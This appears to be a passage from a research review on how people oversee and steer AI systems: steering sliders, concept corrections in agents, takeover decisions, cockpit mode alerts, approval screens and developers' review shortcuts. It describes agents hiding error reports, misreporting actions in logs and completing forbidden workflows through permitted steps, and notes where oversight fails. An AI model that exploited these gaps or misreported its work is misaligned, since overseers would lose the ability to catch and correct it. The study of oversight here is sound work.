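### Seeing and setting what a chatbot assumes about you

TalkTuner, a 2024 dashboard from Chen and colleagues, let people see a chatbot's estimates of who they were, pin any of them to a different value and get a new answer. Nineteen people asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried the plain chatbot, the dashboard without controls and the full dashboard. Sixteen of them were students or researchers, and the chatbot ran on a Llama 2 model that is now several generations old. The study is therefore more useful for identifying kinds of reaction than for estimating how common they are.

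One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and then set socioeconomic status to "low". The chatbot returned an eight-day trip. A user could easily foresee a cheaper hotel from that label, but not a shorter trip than the one requested. In the researchers' own earlier tests, the same setting had led the chatbot to say there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

The participant could spot the shorter trip because he had asked for ten days. A traveller who had never seen the earlier list of flights would have had no reason to doubt the false answer. Users are therefore more likely to notice a surprise if they already know what the answer should contain, but people often consult a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

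The dashboard raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the chatbot's estimates about them were right, which they could easily check because they knew their own age and education. The controls also increased trust because users could correct a wrong estimate and get a more suitable answer.

The same controls also let users ask one question as different people. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers this way. Three noticed that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. One woman was sad to learn that the settings that produced a better answer didn't match her own profile. A user of the plain chatbot would have seen only one answer, with no others to compare it to.

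The fall in trust seems better founded than the rise. A user who gets a worse answer after changing only the gender has learned something about the chatbot's answers, though one regenerated answer could also differ by chance. Seeing their age displayed correctly tells a user only that the chatbot identified it. The chatbot could correctly identify someone as a 25-year-old graduate and still be wrong about flights. Chen and colleagues describe users as calibrating their trust to the accuracy of the user model, but trust is calibrated in the sense used here only if it matches the reliability of the chatbot's advice.

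An estimate that is wrong about the user could also be a correct reading of the chatbot's state. The man who planned the Maldives trip kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that this was because the chatbot had classified him as a woman. An operator needs to know how the chatbot has classified the user, but might wrongly dismiss the dashboard as broken when the classification is false.

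Users can also forget a value they have set. For example, a user might pin socioeconomic status to "low" to get tips on cheap clothes, then ask about flights an hour later in the same conversation. The setting still applies, much like the cruise control that Degani had forgotten. TalkTuner marks the value as pinned, so a user who looks can catch the mistake, but nobody tested whether users would catch it.

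### Sliders that steer the writing

*DimSteer* gave people finer control than TalkTuner did. Moving one of its sliders steers the model by a chosen amount and rewrites the draft. Sixteen people with experience writing prompts revised five short texts, such as an urgent message about a software crash, with the sliders and the same five by prompting. They weren't allowed to prompt while using the sliders, although the full system allows both.

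| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind" (median, out of 7) | 5 | 6 |
| Time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Revisions per text (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| People who felt more in control with this interface | 7 | 9 |
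| People who would rather use it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

The evidence that the sliders reduce effort is convincing for tasks like these. Every participant rated mental demand lower and finished faster with the sliders, even though a new setting took about 15 seconds on average to take effect. But the sliders did not clearly make people feel more in control. Chance could easily produce the 9 to 7 split, and the ban on prompting probably counted against the sliders. Those who preferred prompting liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted.

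Participants felt just as successful, but nobody else judged the finished texts. They may have produced equally good writing with less work, or they may have settled for what the sliders could do. A writer who wanted a tense message and found a slider for "Urgency" might decide that they had wanted urgency.

That possibility matters for the study's most striking result. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, yet 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for them in a prompt. The paper interprets this as recognition, meaning that people know a useful option when they see it. One participant, who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, said of a slider called "Dissonance", "I couldn't think of how to describe it".

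Some of the examples fit this interpretation less well, because each person said what they wanted to change before seeing the sliders. One asked for "more seriousness" and then welcomed the "Formality" slider. Another wanted a message to be more to the point and chose "Directness". Both could have typed their request into a prompt, even if they lacked the exact word.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared the names of these sliders with names suggested by an ordinary chatbot, without knowing which were which. They found 81% of the slider names useful, compared with 84% of the chatbot's, and called 29% of the slider names useful but unexpected, compared with 17% of the chatbot's. A list of good suggestions might therefore have produced part of the effect without any steering.

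Discovering a concept through its slider could make misplaced confidence harder to detect. Someone who asks for less formality already has some idea of what the result should look like, but someone who first sees "Dissonance" as a slider name may learn what the word means in this context by watching what the slider does, so any result would seem to fit the label. This is an inference, and the study offers only hints about it.

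### How writers dealt with imperfect sliders

The participants trusted the labels with some reservations. They gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 to the statements that labels accurately described the changes and that the text changed as they expected. They were less sure that the sliders changed only what their labels described. The median for that statement was 4.5, not reliably above the neutral midpoint, so some participants had probably noticed side effects.

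During the slider tasks, 13 people used a view that highlights differences between drafts, and nine kept it open throughout. *DimSteer* presents this as evidence that writers actively checked the sliders. But 11 had also used the view when prompting, and six had kept it open, so most of this checking may have been a habit of careful editing rather than suspicion of the labels.

People who weren't satisfied with a slider could reset it, ignore it or make their own. Five of the 16 made their own by typing in a quality they wanted. The system then took about 19 seconds to build a steering vector from contrasting descriptions of that quality and add a new slider. The researchers think these people wanted a control that the system hadn't offered, which is different from noticing that an existing slider was mislabelled.

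A custom slider can also be mislabelled, because the user names it but the system produces the vector, which may not match what the user meant. Users may be less inclined to question a label they wrote themselves.

### Feeling in control and predicting correctly

None of these four studies measured sense of control, trust, confidence and accuracy together. A dash in the table means the quantity was not among the study's main questions.

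| Study | Sense of control | Trust | Confidence in predicting | Accuracy of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karny and colleagues, 2025 (80 people, display only) | – | Higher at the end with the display, but no difference in how much it changed | No difference | Tested only before the display appeared, and against the gauge |
| Karny and colleagues, 2026 (246 people, display only) | – | – | Displays curbed overconfidence | Better with either display |
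| Chen and colleagues (19 people, display and settings) | Higher, by participants' own account | Rose when the chatbot's picture of the user was right, fell when users found bias | – | – |
| *DimSteer* (16 people, sliders) | Split 9 to 7 | Labels rated fairly accurate | – | Users rated afterwards whether changes matched their expectations |

The last cell comes closest to testing whether people can predict what a steering control will do, but it relies on memory. After reading the new draft, people may come to believe that they expected it. A real test would have them describe the change, or pick the draft they expect from several, before moving the slider.

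No study seems to have tested how well people who operate activation steering can predict its effects. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared three steering interfaces with plain prompting and found that the chatbots' answers followed users' preferences, but it did not test whether users could predict those answers. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) had people rate the emotion in steered texts without asking them to predict the effect of a given steering strength.

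In the debugging interviews by Labarta and colleagues, one participant fixed a misclassified image on the fourth try without identifying the fault or the component that caused it. The participant moved sliders, watched the result and tried again, without predicting what each change would do. This works when each attempt is quick and harmless, but an agent's operator may not get a second attempt if the first setting lets the agent delete the wrong folder.

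Six of the eight participants in those interviews based their trust on how the classifier responded to the sliders. This is a better basis than the plausible-looking explanations some had relied on before, though growing familiarity may explain part of the shift because the sliders always came second. People can still draw overly strong conclusions from these responses. Even the only participant who correctly understood the slider called a successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis", although removing one component can fix an answer for more than one reason. The same participant did acknowledge some limits elsewhere.

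Research on prompting gives stronger evidence that people can overestimate how much they steer a model. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) asked people to reproduce a given picture with one of ten image generators. Judges found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. When people could revise their prompts several times, they got closer to the target only 62% of the time. The researchers then had an automatic method edit each person's first prompt without seeing the target, and it produced more than half as much improvement as people's own revisions.

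A person whose third picture is better than the first will naturally credit their own revisions, even though edits unrelated to the goal could have produced much of the improvement. The study didn't measure whether people felt in control, and steering vectors may be easier or harder to aim than prompts. Still, a fair test of a slider needs a comparison like the study's blind edits, with changes made by someone, or something, that doesn't know what the user wants.

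### Sliders that do not do what they claim

Experiments with fake controls test the sense of control more directly. In *The illusion of control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random. An operator who reacts this way to a misleading slider will keep adjusting it instead of questioning its label.

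The effect on satisfaction now looks much smaller. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran a larger version with 762 people drawn from a random sample of American households. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that showed a random seventh of the feed at each position, and others had a different button or no control.

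The 2018 work found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point out of seven. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. One reason is that only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it, and those who didn't use it felt no more in control than people without one.

Among people who used the fake slider, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. This increase was at least as large as the one for the working slider, although both estimates were uncertain enough to allow for no effect. If using a slider did make people feel more in control, that feeling did not help them tell a real control from a fake one. People also chose whether to use the slider, and Hsu and colleagues could adjust for only some of the differences between those who did and those who didn't.

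Merely having a choice doesn't seem to create much of an illusion of control either. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* found in 17 experiments with 10,825 people that choosing rarely makes people feel more likely to get a good result when it doesn't affect their chances. Earlier psychologists had believed that people feel luckier when they pick their own lottery ticket. It would therefore be wrong to assume that any slider raises its user's confidence just by being there.

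Trust can also rise when people use sliders that don't touch a model's internals. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight sliders that changed only the instructions in its prompt. They valued the autonomy and reported greater trust. The study compared kinds of conversation rather than interfaces, so it's unclear how much of the trust came from the sliders. But if a steering interface raises trust, that alone isn't evidence that users understand or care about what happens inside the model.

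The fake slider experiments are relevant to steering because a steering slider can fail in the same way. The fake slider changed the feed at every position, but not in the way its label described. Similarly, turning up the Qwen disclaimer feature removed the disclaimers. Users of either control would see an immediate response and might take it as a sign that the control works.

An experiment could test whether operators' confidence in a caution slider comes from knowing what it does or from seeing the agent respond to it. Half of the operators would get the real steering vector, and the other half would get a random vector that changes the activations by the same amount. Both sliders would be labeled "caution." Operators would predict the agent's next actions at each setting, then rate how sure they were and how much in control they felt. If both groups gave similar ratings but only the first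 group predicted well, the operators' confidence would be coming from the slider's responsiveness.

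## Working with AI teammates whose decision rules can be read and edited

When someone corrects a concept in a photograph, the model recomputes its answer and nothing else changes. An agent that keeps acting is different, because each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. If x is what the agent observes, c its list of concept values and a its action, a correction at step t works like this:

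c_t = g(x_t), a_t = f(c′_t), then c_{t+1} = g(x_{t+1})

The corrected values c′_t change the agent's action, and the action changes the next observation. The agent then predicts every concept again from that observation, so a correction can make later predictions better or worse, even for concepts that nobody corrected.

No experiment seems to have tested people changing an agent's internal concepts while working beside it. But researchers have simulated such changes, and have tested people who could read or edit an AI teammate's rules, adjust its behaviour, or decide when to take over from it.

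### Correcting concepts during a game of tag

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) introduces concept policies, which apply the concept bottleneck to agents that learn by trial and error. In the paper's game, two robots defended a goal against two attackers, and a robot could remove an opponent by tagging it. At each step, a defender predicted whether an opponent was within range, which strategy the attackers were following, which opponent to chase, and each opponent's angle and position. It chose its action from these predictions alone.

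The defenders learned in simulation and then played on real robots without further training. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the concept predictions got much worse. For example, the defenders misjudged the attackers' strategy about half the time.

| Concepts corrected at every step | Games won in simulation | Games won on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
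| All five | 84% | 95% |
| Range, strategy and target | 84% | 20% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| Angle and position only | 78% | 80% |

The real robots' performance recovered when an algorithm supplied the right values at every step, but a person could not have made those corrections during a game because the angles and positions change constantly. A human observer could perhaps have told a robot which opponent to chase or which side the attackers were coming from, but correcting range, strategy and target without the angles and positions made no clear difference.

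In one comparison, the robots won 80% of games when the algorithm corrected only the angles and positions, but 60% when it also corrected range and target. Zabounidis and colleagues think the win rate fell partly because the extra corrections made the predictions of strategy less accurate. Each policy played only 20 real games, so the difference could easily be chance. A test over 1,000 simulated games gives better evidence that settings interact. When the researchers made both defenders chase the same opponent, the team won less often, although either opponent could be a sensible target for one robot.

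Later research also simulated the person. *LICORICE* (2024), for example, reports that after researchers deliberately corrupted agents' concept values, performance recovered as more of the values were corrected. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the benefit also depends on which concepts the developer includes. Choosing concepts that affect the agent's decisions raised the score after corrections by 87% over the alternatives in a simple grid world, but by only 0.5% in a boxing game.

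### Finding out what an agent relies on

A list of concept values doesn't show which ones affect the agent's decisions. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) identified these by replacing values with fixed ones and measuring how much the team's score fell. The agents worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen, fetching tomatoes, cooking soup and delivering it.

In one pair, one agent brought tomatoes to the pot while the other handled the dishes. Their score collapsed when Grupen replaced what each agent had predicted about its partner. Another pair worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same replacement didn't hurt their score. Someone watching only the scores might have thought both pairs were cooperating.

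The agents that did cooperate relied almost entirely on which way their partner was facing. Replacing their other predictions about the partner, such as its position, hardly affected the score. An operator who corrected an agent's prediction of its partner's position would have seen little effect and might have concluded that the control was broken. A mistake about the partner's orientation could have ruined the team's work. When Grupen trained new agents without the orientation concept, they came to depend on whether the partner was holding soup.

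Replacing an agent's predictions about itself also exposed agents that contributed nothing, because the score stayed the same. One weakness of such tests is that an agent may fail only because it has never encountered the replacement value. Grupen repeated the orientation test with values that occur in normal play and got the same result.

Researchers ran these experiments on finished agents and averaged each result over many games. An operator in the middle of a job has only one game and can't replay it with a different value.

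### Editing a teammate's decision tree

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people change an agent's rules in an experiment reported in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a score for the soups they deliver. For most participants, the AI cook followed a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action such as "get an onion". Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens, and the groups differed in what happened between rounds.

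| Group (10 people each) | AI teammate | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person could change the tree, with no time limit |
| Self-modifying AI | Decision tree | The AI retrained for five minutes, then the person saw the new tree |
| Viewing | Decision tree | The person saw the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | The same tree as in the viewing group | The person saw nothing |
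| Neural network | A network trained with many different partners | The person saw nothing |

In one kitchen, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass items across. Teams with the neural network did significantly better there than all four other groups, and editing the tree gave no significant advantage. In the other kitchen, the cooks could work alone, but soups that mixed onions and tomatoes earned more. There, people who edited the tree did better than those who only viewed it and those who never saw it, and did not differ significantly from those who worked with the neural network.

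Viewing the tree brought no measurable gain in either kitchen. This is the fairest test of readability, because the viewing and hidden-tree groups had the same teammate. The neural network's success is weaker evidence about readability, because the network performed better to begin with. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points in the divided kitchen and 295 in the other, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees.

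The advantage of editing may come partly from the scoring. The researchers compared each person's best round, so a bad edit did not hurt the result if a later one worked. Editing also seems to have made scores more varied, which tends to raise the best score even if the average stays the same. In the divided kitchen, for example, some people in the editing group beat the neural network group's best score in later rounds, although their group did worse overall.

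The improvement over the four rounds is better evidence. In the open kitchen, the editing group and the group whose AI retrained itself both improved significantly, while the other groups didn't. So changing the teammate seems to help, whether the person or the AI makes the change. Participants rated the teamwork as smoother when they had made the changes themselves.

The trees were also very simple. After the researchers removed redundant branches, they had only two and three possible endings, while people editing them could build trees with up to 16. People may have succeeded by writing better rules rather than by understanding the old ones. Those who already knew about decision trees improved more in the open kitchen, but no group there came close to the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs scored by sharing ingredients.

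The researchers didn't ask participants to predict what their teammate would do, so the experiment didn't measure mode awareness. The game also stopped while participants edited the tree, so they were under no time pressure.

### When reading the rules takes time from the task

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that paired people with a robot helper in the building game Minecraft. The helper gathered materials and crafted parts, and its rules changed as the job moved through five phases. During the work, the screen showed people either no explanation, a short phrase about what the helper was doing, or its full decision tree with the active branch highlighted.

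In the first study, 48 people watched recorded play that paused every two minutes for questions. Explanations did not change what participants noticed about the current situation, such as what the helper was doing, because participants could already see the helper's view of the game. Both explanations helped them understand how the helper made decisions, but only the tree helped them predict its next action or what it would do in other circumstances.

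This experiment comes closer to measuring mode awareness than the others with readable models, and it shows that displaying an agent's rules can improve that awareness. But the participants were only watching, so they could study the tree without neglecting a task of their own.

In the second study, 30 experienced players built a house with the helper. The researchers split them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with an explanation, and longer still when the display also showed what the helper inferred about their own actions.

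Paleja and colleagues conclude that reading the display took experts more time than it saved them. Suppose the display takes two minutes to read over the whole job. A novice who would otherwise waste four minutes duplicating the helper's work finishes two minutes sooner, while an expert who would have wasted one minute finishes a minute later. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't track where participants looked, and they divided them into experts and novices only after seeing two clusters in the building times.

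People also rated the helper as more intelligent and a better teammate with the tree than without an explanation, although the helper followed the same rules in every condition. The tree didn't speed up either group, so a display can improve someone's opinion of an agent without improving the work they do together. These ratings don't prove that people relied on the helper too much.

This drawback depends on whether the operator of a software agent has other work. Someone who only watches the agent is more like the people in the first study, while someone who writes code as the agent runs in the background is more like the builders.

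### Setting a partner's behaviour before each round

Another Overcooked experiment tested seeing a setting separately from choosing it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an AI cook with adjustable rewards for particular actions. The cook received the settings as part of its input, so they were not internal concept controls, though they looked like them to the player. Each of the two controls, "Delivering Dishes" and "Onions in Pot", could be set to "Discourage", "Neutral" or "Encourage".

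Each of the 116 participants played with three partners: one whose settings they chose, one with fixed settings they could see, and one with hidden settings. After each round, they rated the partner. The analysis adjusted for the team's score to compare how people felt about partners that had done equally well.

People found a partner more predictable when they could see its settings, but choosing the settings didn't make it any more predictable. Choosing did make the partner seem more effective and enjoyable. Compared with just seeing the settings, it raised the effectiveness rating about as much as delivering one and a half more dishes would have. This suggests that control can make people overestimate an agent's work, though a partner could also be more useful in ways the score doesn't capture.

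When people could choose any settings at the end, they often encouraged one behaviour and discouraged the other, even in kitchens where other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some evidence that people valued predictability over points. The choices could also reflect ignorance, since participants had only three earlier rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations, and many couldn't have known which was best.

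Ratings also depended on whether the partner seemed to follow its settings. When it seemed not to, people lowered their effectiveness ratings more if they had chosen the settings themselves. Operators may therefore be quick to lose trust in a control that visibly fails. That wouldn't protect them from the hypothetical caution slider, which works as labeled but also hides error reports. No one tested whether the partners' apparent predictability helped people predict what the partners would do.

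### Deciding when to take over

An operator can also stop an agent and do the work themselves. In *Trust me on this*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) studied how to prepare people for this decision by showing them short clips of an agent driving on a simulated motorway. The agent drove well in three lanes, but the researchers had deliberately given it a flaw in the leftmost lane, where it only sped up or only slowed down.

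There were too many possible sets of clips to test them all, so a program started from random sets and kept recombining the better ones. For each set it tried, a second model learned to imitate the agent from those clips alone, and the program scored the set by how well that model predicted the agent's actions elsewhere:

score = average of log P(agent's action | situation)

The 160 participants each saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of clips. They then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Those who had seen the high-scoring clips were more likely to pick the scene where the agent was about to drive badly (p = 0.02).

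The result shows that the choice of examples matters, but there was no group without clips, so the difference may have come from the low-scoring set misleading people rather than the high-scoring set helping them. The task was also easier than a real takeover because participants knew they had to pick one of two scenes, and the traffic did not move on while they decided. Someone supervising a car has to notice on their own when to take over, and someone supervising a software agent may have to find that moment in a long log.

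The score also has a weakness, because it treats every situation as equally important. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its time in the left lane, and two sets of clips let the imitating model predict its actions with these probabilities:

| Clips | Other lanes | Left lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.95 | 0.20 | −0.207 |
| Set B | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.211 |

Set A scores slightly higher, although it badly misrepresents the only lane where anyone needs to take over. Menkes and colleagues recognise the general problem, pointing out that empty roads may be fairly common in the data but that the agent's behaviour there hardly matters to the person deciding whether to intervene.

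People also don't learn from clips the way the imitating model does. In a pilot study, participants saw a summary of one agent and tried to pick that agent out from others. If the summary contained a crash, they tended to choose scenes with crashes, regardless of the agents' speeds and lane changes. They seem to have remembered the agent as one that crashes, which is little help in predicting when it will crash. The operator who watched an agent delete a folder may likewise look out for deletions and not notice that the agent has failed to report errors.

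### Effects that arrive late

A control can have one effect immediately and the opposite effect a moment later. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of people guided an AI that was balancing a pole on a moving cart. One player could place two circles on the screen that attracted the cart, while the other could see where the cart needed to go. A circle on the right first pulls the cart right. This tips the pole left, so the AI drives the cart left to get back under it. A bigger circle on the right therefore ends up sending the cart left.

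The players got no explanation of this, yet 14 pairs reached what the researchers considered a good level within 30 minutes. Success ranged from 26% to 92% of the gates the cart had to pass. The circles overrode the AI's choice on only about 4% to 18% of steps, and pairs that overrode it more often did no better.

So people can learn to use a control that works backwards, even without knowing why. But the participants saw each result within seconds and could start again after every failure. An operator whose slider takes dozens of steps to show an effect would get far less practice in the same half hour, and other changes during those steps would make the cause harder to identify. Of the 22 participants who knew that an AI was controlling the cart, 15 said they forgot about it while playing. Like the pilots who got by with a few familiar methods, they could operate the system without thinking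 about what the automation was doing.

This may soon become a practical problem in robotics. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes steering them in real time along internal directions for concepts such as speed. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) goes further, with features that change what a robot perceives, which object it selects and where it locates that object. If an operator shifts the perceived location of a cup, they may not notice the mistake until the gripper misses it.

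Some of these controls also change strength automatically. The method in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps adjusting the activations during a movement to balance the steering goal against finishing the task. An operator who asked for slower movement might therefore see the robot slow down only where the controller allows it.

This research focuses on what the robots do, while experiments on human operators have mostly used more direct controls. In *SAPS* (2026), people guided a robot's movements by hand while a vision-language-action model did the rest. Fourteen people used it in simulation and 13 on a real robot. People and model together succeeded more often than the model alone, and people intervened for less than half of the task time. They could see the arm respond to their input, so wrong moves were easy to notice and correct. An operator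 who instead changes a feature inside the model has to work out from the robot's later movements whether the change had the effect its label describes.

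## Interface designs that help operators keep track

An interface could reduce how much operators have to infer about a setting's effect from the agent's later behavior. Little of the evidence on how to do this comes from concept controls. *DimSteer* let users compare drafts from before and after they moved a slider. Karny and colleagues found that a live display of a chatbot's traits improved people's predictions, though those people couldn't steer the chatbot. The other measures come from cockpits, screens for approving an agent's actions, or tests on models without an operator.

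### Changes that operators miss

When a Boeing 777 changes mode, it highlights the new mode's label at the top of the main display for ten seconds. Li, Horn and colleagues added a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading figure that the active mode controls (*Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, 2020). Twenty people with between 40 and 11,000 hours of flight experience watched a recorded landing approach with each display. They had to call out every mode change, as well as changes in speed and altitude.

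Participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without. The scenario seems to have contained six label changes, so detection rose from about 58% to 80%. Ratings of mental demand fell from 58 to 51 out of 100. But the participants knew that changes were coming, weren't flying the aircraft, and didn't have to know what any mode meant.

Touch may alert busy people better than sight. In an experiment by Sklar and Sarter, 21 flight instructors flew a simulator whose automation sometimes changed mode without a command. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), those who had only the usual visual labels noticed 83% of the changes. Those who felt a vibration on the wrist, with or without the labels, noticed nearly all the changes. They usually responded about a second sooner, and in one case took two seconds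 instead of five. They sometimes missed a vibration while that arm was busy with the controls.

Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the advantage was largest under heavy workload. The vibrations didn't make pilots worse at their other tasks. Pilots could tell which of two changes had occurred by whether the vibration was on the inner or outer wrist, and they misread only 7 of 168. Coloured cues at the edge of vision were even easier to tell apart (1 error in 576), but pilots still missed many of them. Li and colleagues cite research in which continuous audio alerts kept people informed about one task but disrupted others.

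A steering interface would have to use these signals only for changes that matter, such as the strength crossing 3, the level at which the invented agent stops reporting errors. The self-adjusting caution control described earlier changes strength at every token, so a vibration for each change would never stop.

Telling operators to pay closer attention is not a substitute for an interface that helps them keep track. Mumaw, Billman and Feary conclude in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that pilots can't stay aware of everything throughout a flight and that urging them to be vigilant won't help. Attention to a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes.

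### Signals that operators see but misread

Operators can notice a label without understanding it. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a simulator experiment in which researchers put a Boeing 747 into a cruise mode that would stop it from descending at the planned point. Only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the label showing the wrong mode and did nothing. Many were surprised when the aircraft didn't descend. Drawing attention to the label with a green border or a vibration would not have helped the nine who had already looked at it.

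These pilots needed to know what the mode would do next. An interface could preview this. The closest evidence comes from approval screens, where a person allows or denies an agent's next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the user connects it with the earlier step.

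Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. Two of the screens, the log and the consequence screen, contained the same facts. The log listed them chronologically, while the consequence screen stated what the action would cause and linked to the events that supported that prediction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload (out of 100) |
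|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, people did 7.9 points better with it than with the log, but the plausible range was from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

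A preview for a slider would be harder to build than the consequence screen, which describes files and events that already exist, because nobody can calculate what an agent will do at a new setting. A developer could instead run the agent at the old and new settings in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of its working environment), then list how many files it edited and how many errors it reported at each setting. Side-effect forecasts like the one from Ong and colleagues could suggest what else to list.

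Such a preview is only a sample. Suppose a new setting silences error reports in one run out of five. Three trial runs would all look normal 51% of the time (0.8³), and ten runs would still miss the problem 11% of the time. An operator who sees three clean runs could easily become more confident in a false belief than one who had no preview.

Comparing results before and after a change has a similar limit, because an agent may act differently in two runs at the same setting. The interface would need several runs at each setting to separate the slider's effect from ordinary variation. This is less of a problem for *DimSteer*'s view of the differences between drafts, because the writer cares about that particular draft, whatever caused the changes.

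Designers can also limit a slider's range so that it ends where the labelled behaviour stops increasing steadily or an important side effect begins. This would be better than stopping where the text breaks down, as Ong and colleagues did in their tests, because Gemma's collective "we" appeared in fluent text, well inside such a range. No experiment appears to have tested whether limits reduce surprises, and operators might assume that every setting they can reach is safe.

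### Trust that nobody checks

These displays help only if operators look at them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee software agents. The developers restricted agents in advance, planned jobs with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work, and one said they didn't care what the agent did in between.

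When reviewing, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the agent's output and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the programming language or library themselves.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which need less watching. But people might not watch more closely during longer tasks. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

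Developers using any of the four shortcuts would miss the fault in the caution slider. The setting wouldn't appear in the plan, the tests could pass, and an empty error log would look fine at a glance. A warning on a live screen also wouldn't much help developers who aren't watching it. An interface for them should probably show the setting, and any change to it during the job, beside the code changes and test results they read.

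Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt such shortcuts by making people think before they accept an answer. For example, they might have to make their own decision before seeing the system's recommendation. Hossain and colleagues draw on a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI advice. For a slider, the interface could have operators predict whether the agent will report more errors, fewer, or about the same at the chosen setting. It could then show the results of trial runs, which would reveal any false belief behind a wrong prediction before it did harm.

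Nobody seems to have tried asking operators for predictions when they use concept controls, so it is unclear how long it would take or how it would affect users' approval. On the approval screens, people took about twice as long with the full evidence as with a short description, so careful checking can be slow. People also get used to consent dialogs and click through them. A designer could therefore ask for a prediction only when an operator first tries a setting, or first uses a familiar one on a new kind of job.

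### When more information makes things worse

The main objection to extra displays is that they take effort to read and can reassure people without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of both problems from three 12-person studies of a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, people found the agent's step-by-step record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. Ten of the 12 finished attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass were wrong. In another task, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

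The researchers then compared three summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. They did best with a summary that set out the task's requirements. The final design built on that summary by also listing the agent's assumptions.

This design helped people find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but had no meaningful effect on overall accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With only 12 participants, these effect sizes are rough, but the pattern is a serious concern because the interface would have looked like a success if judged by speed or users' confidence.

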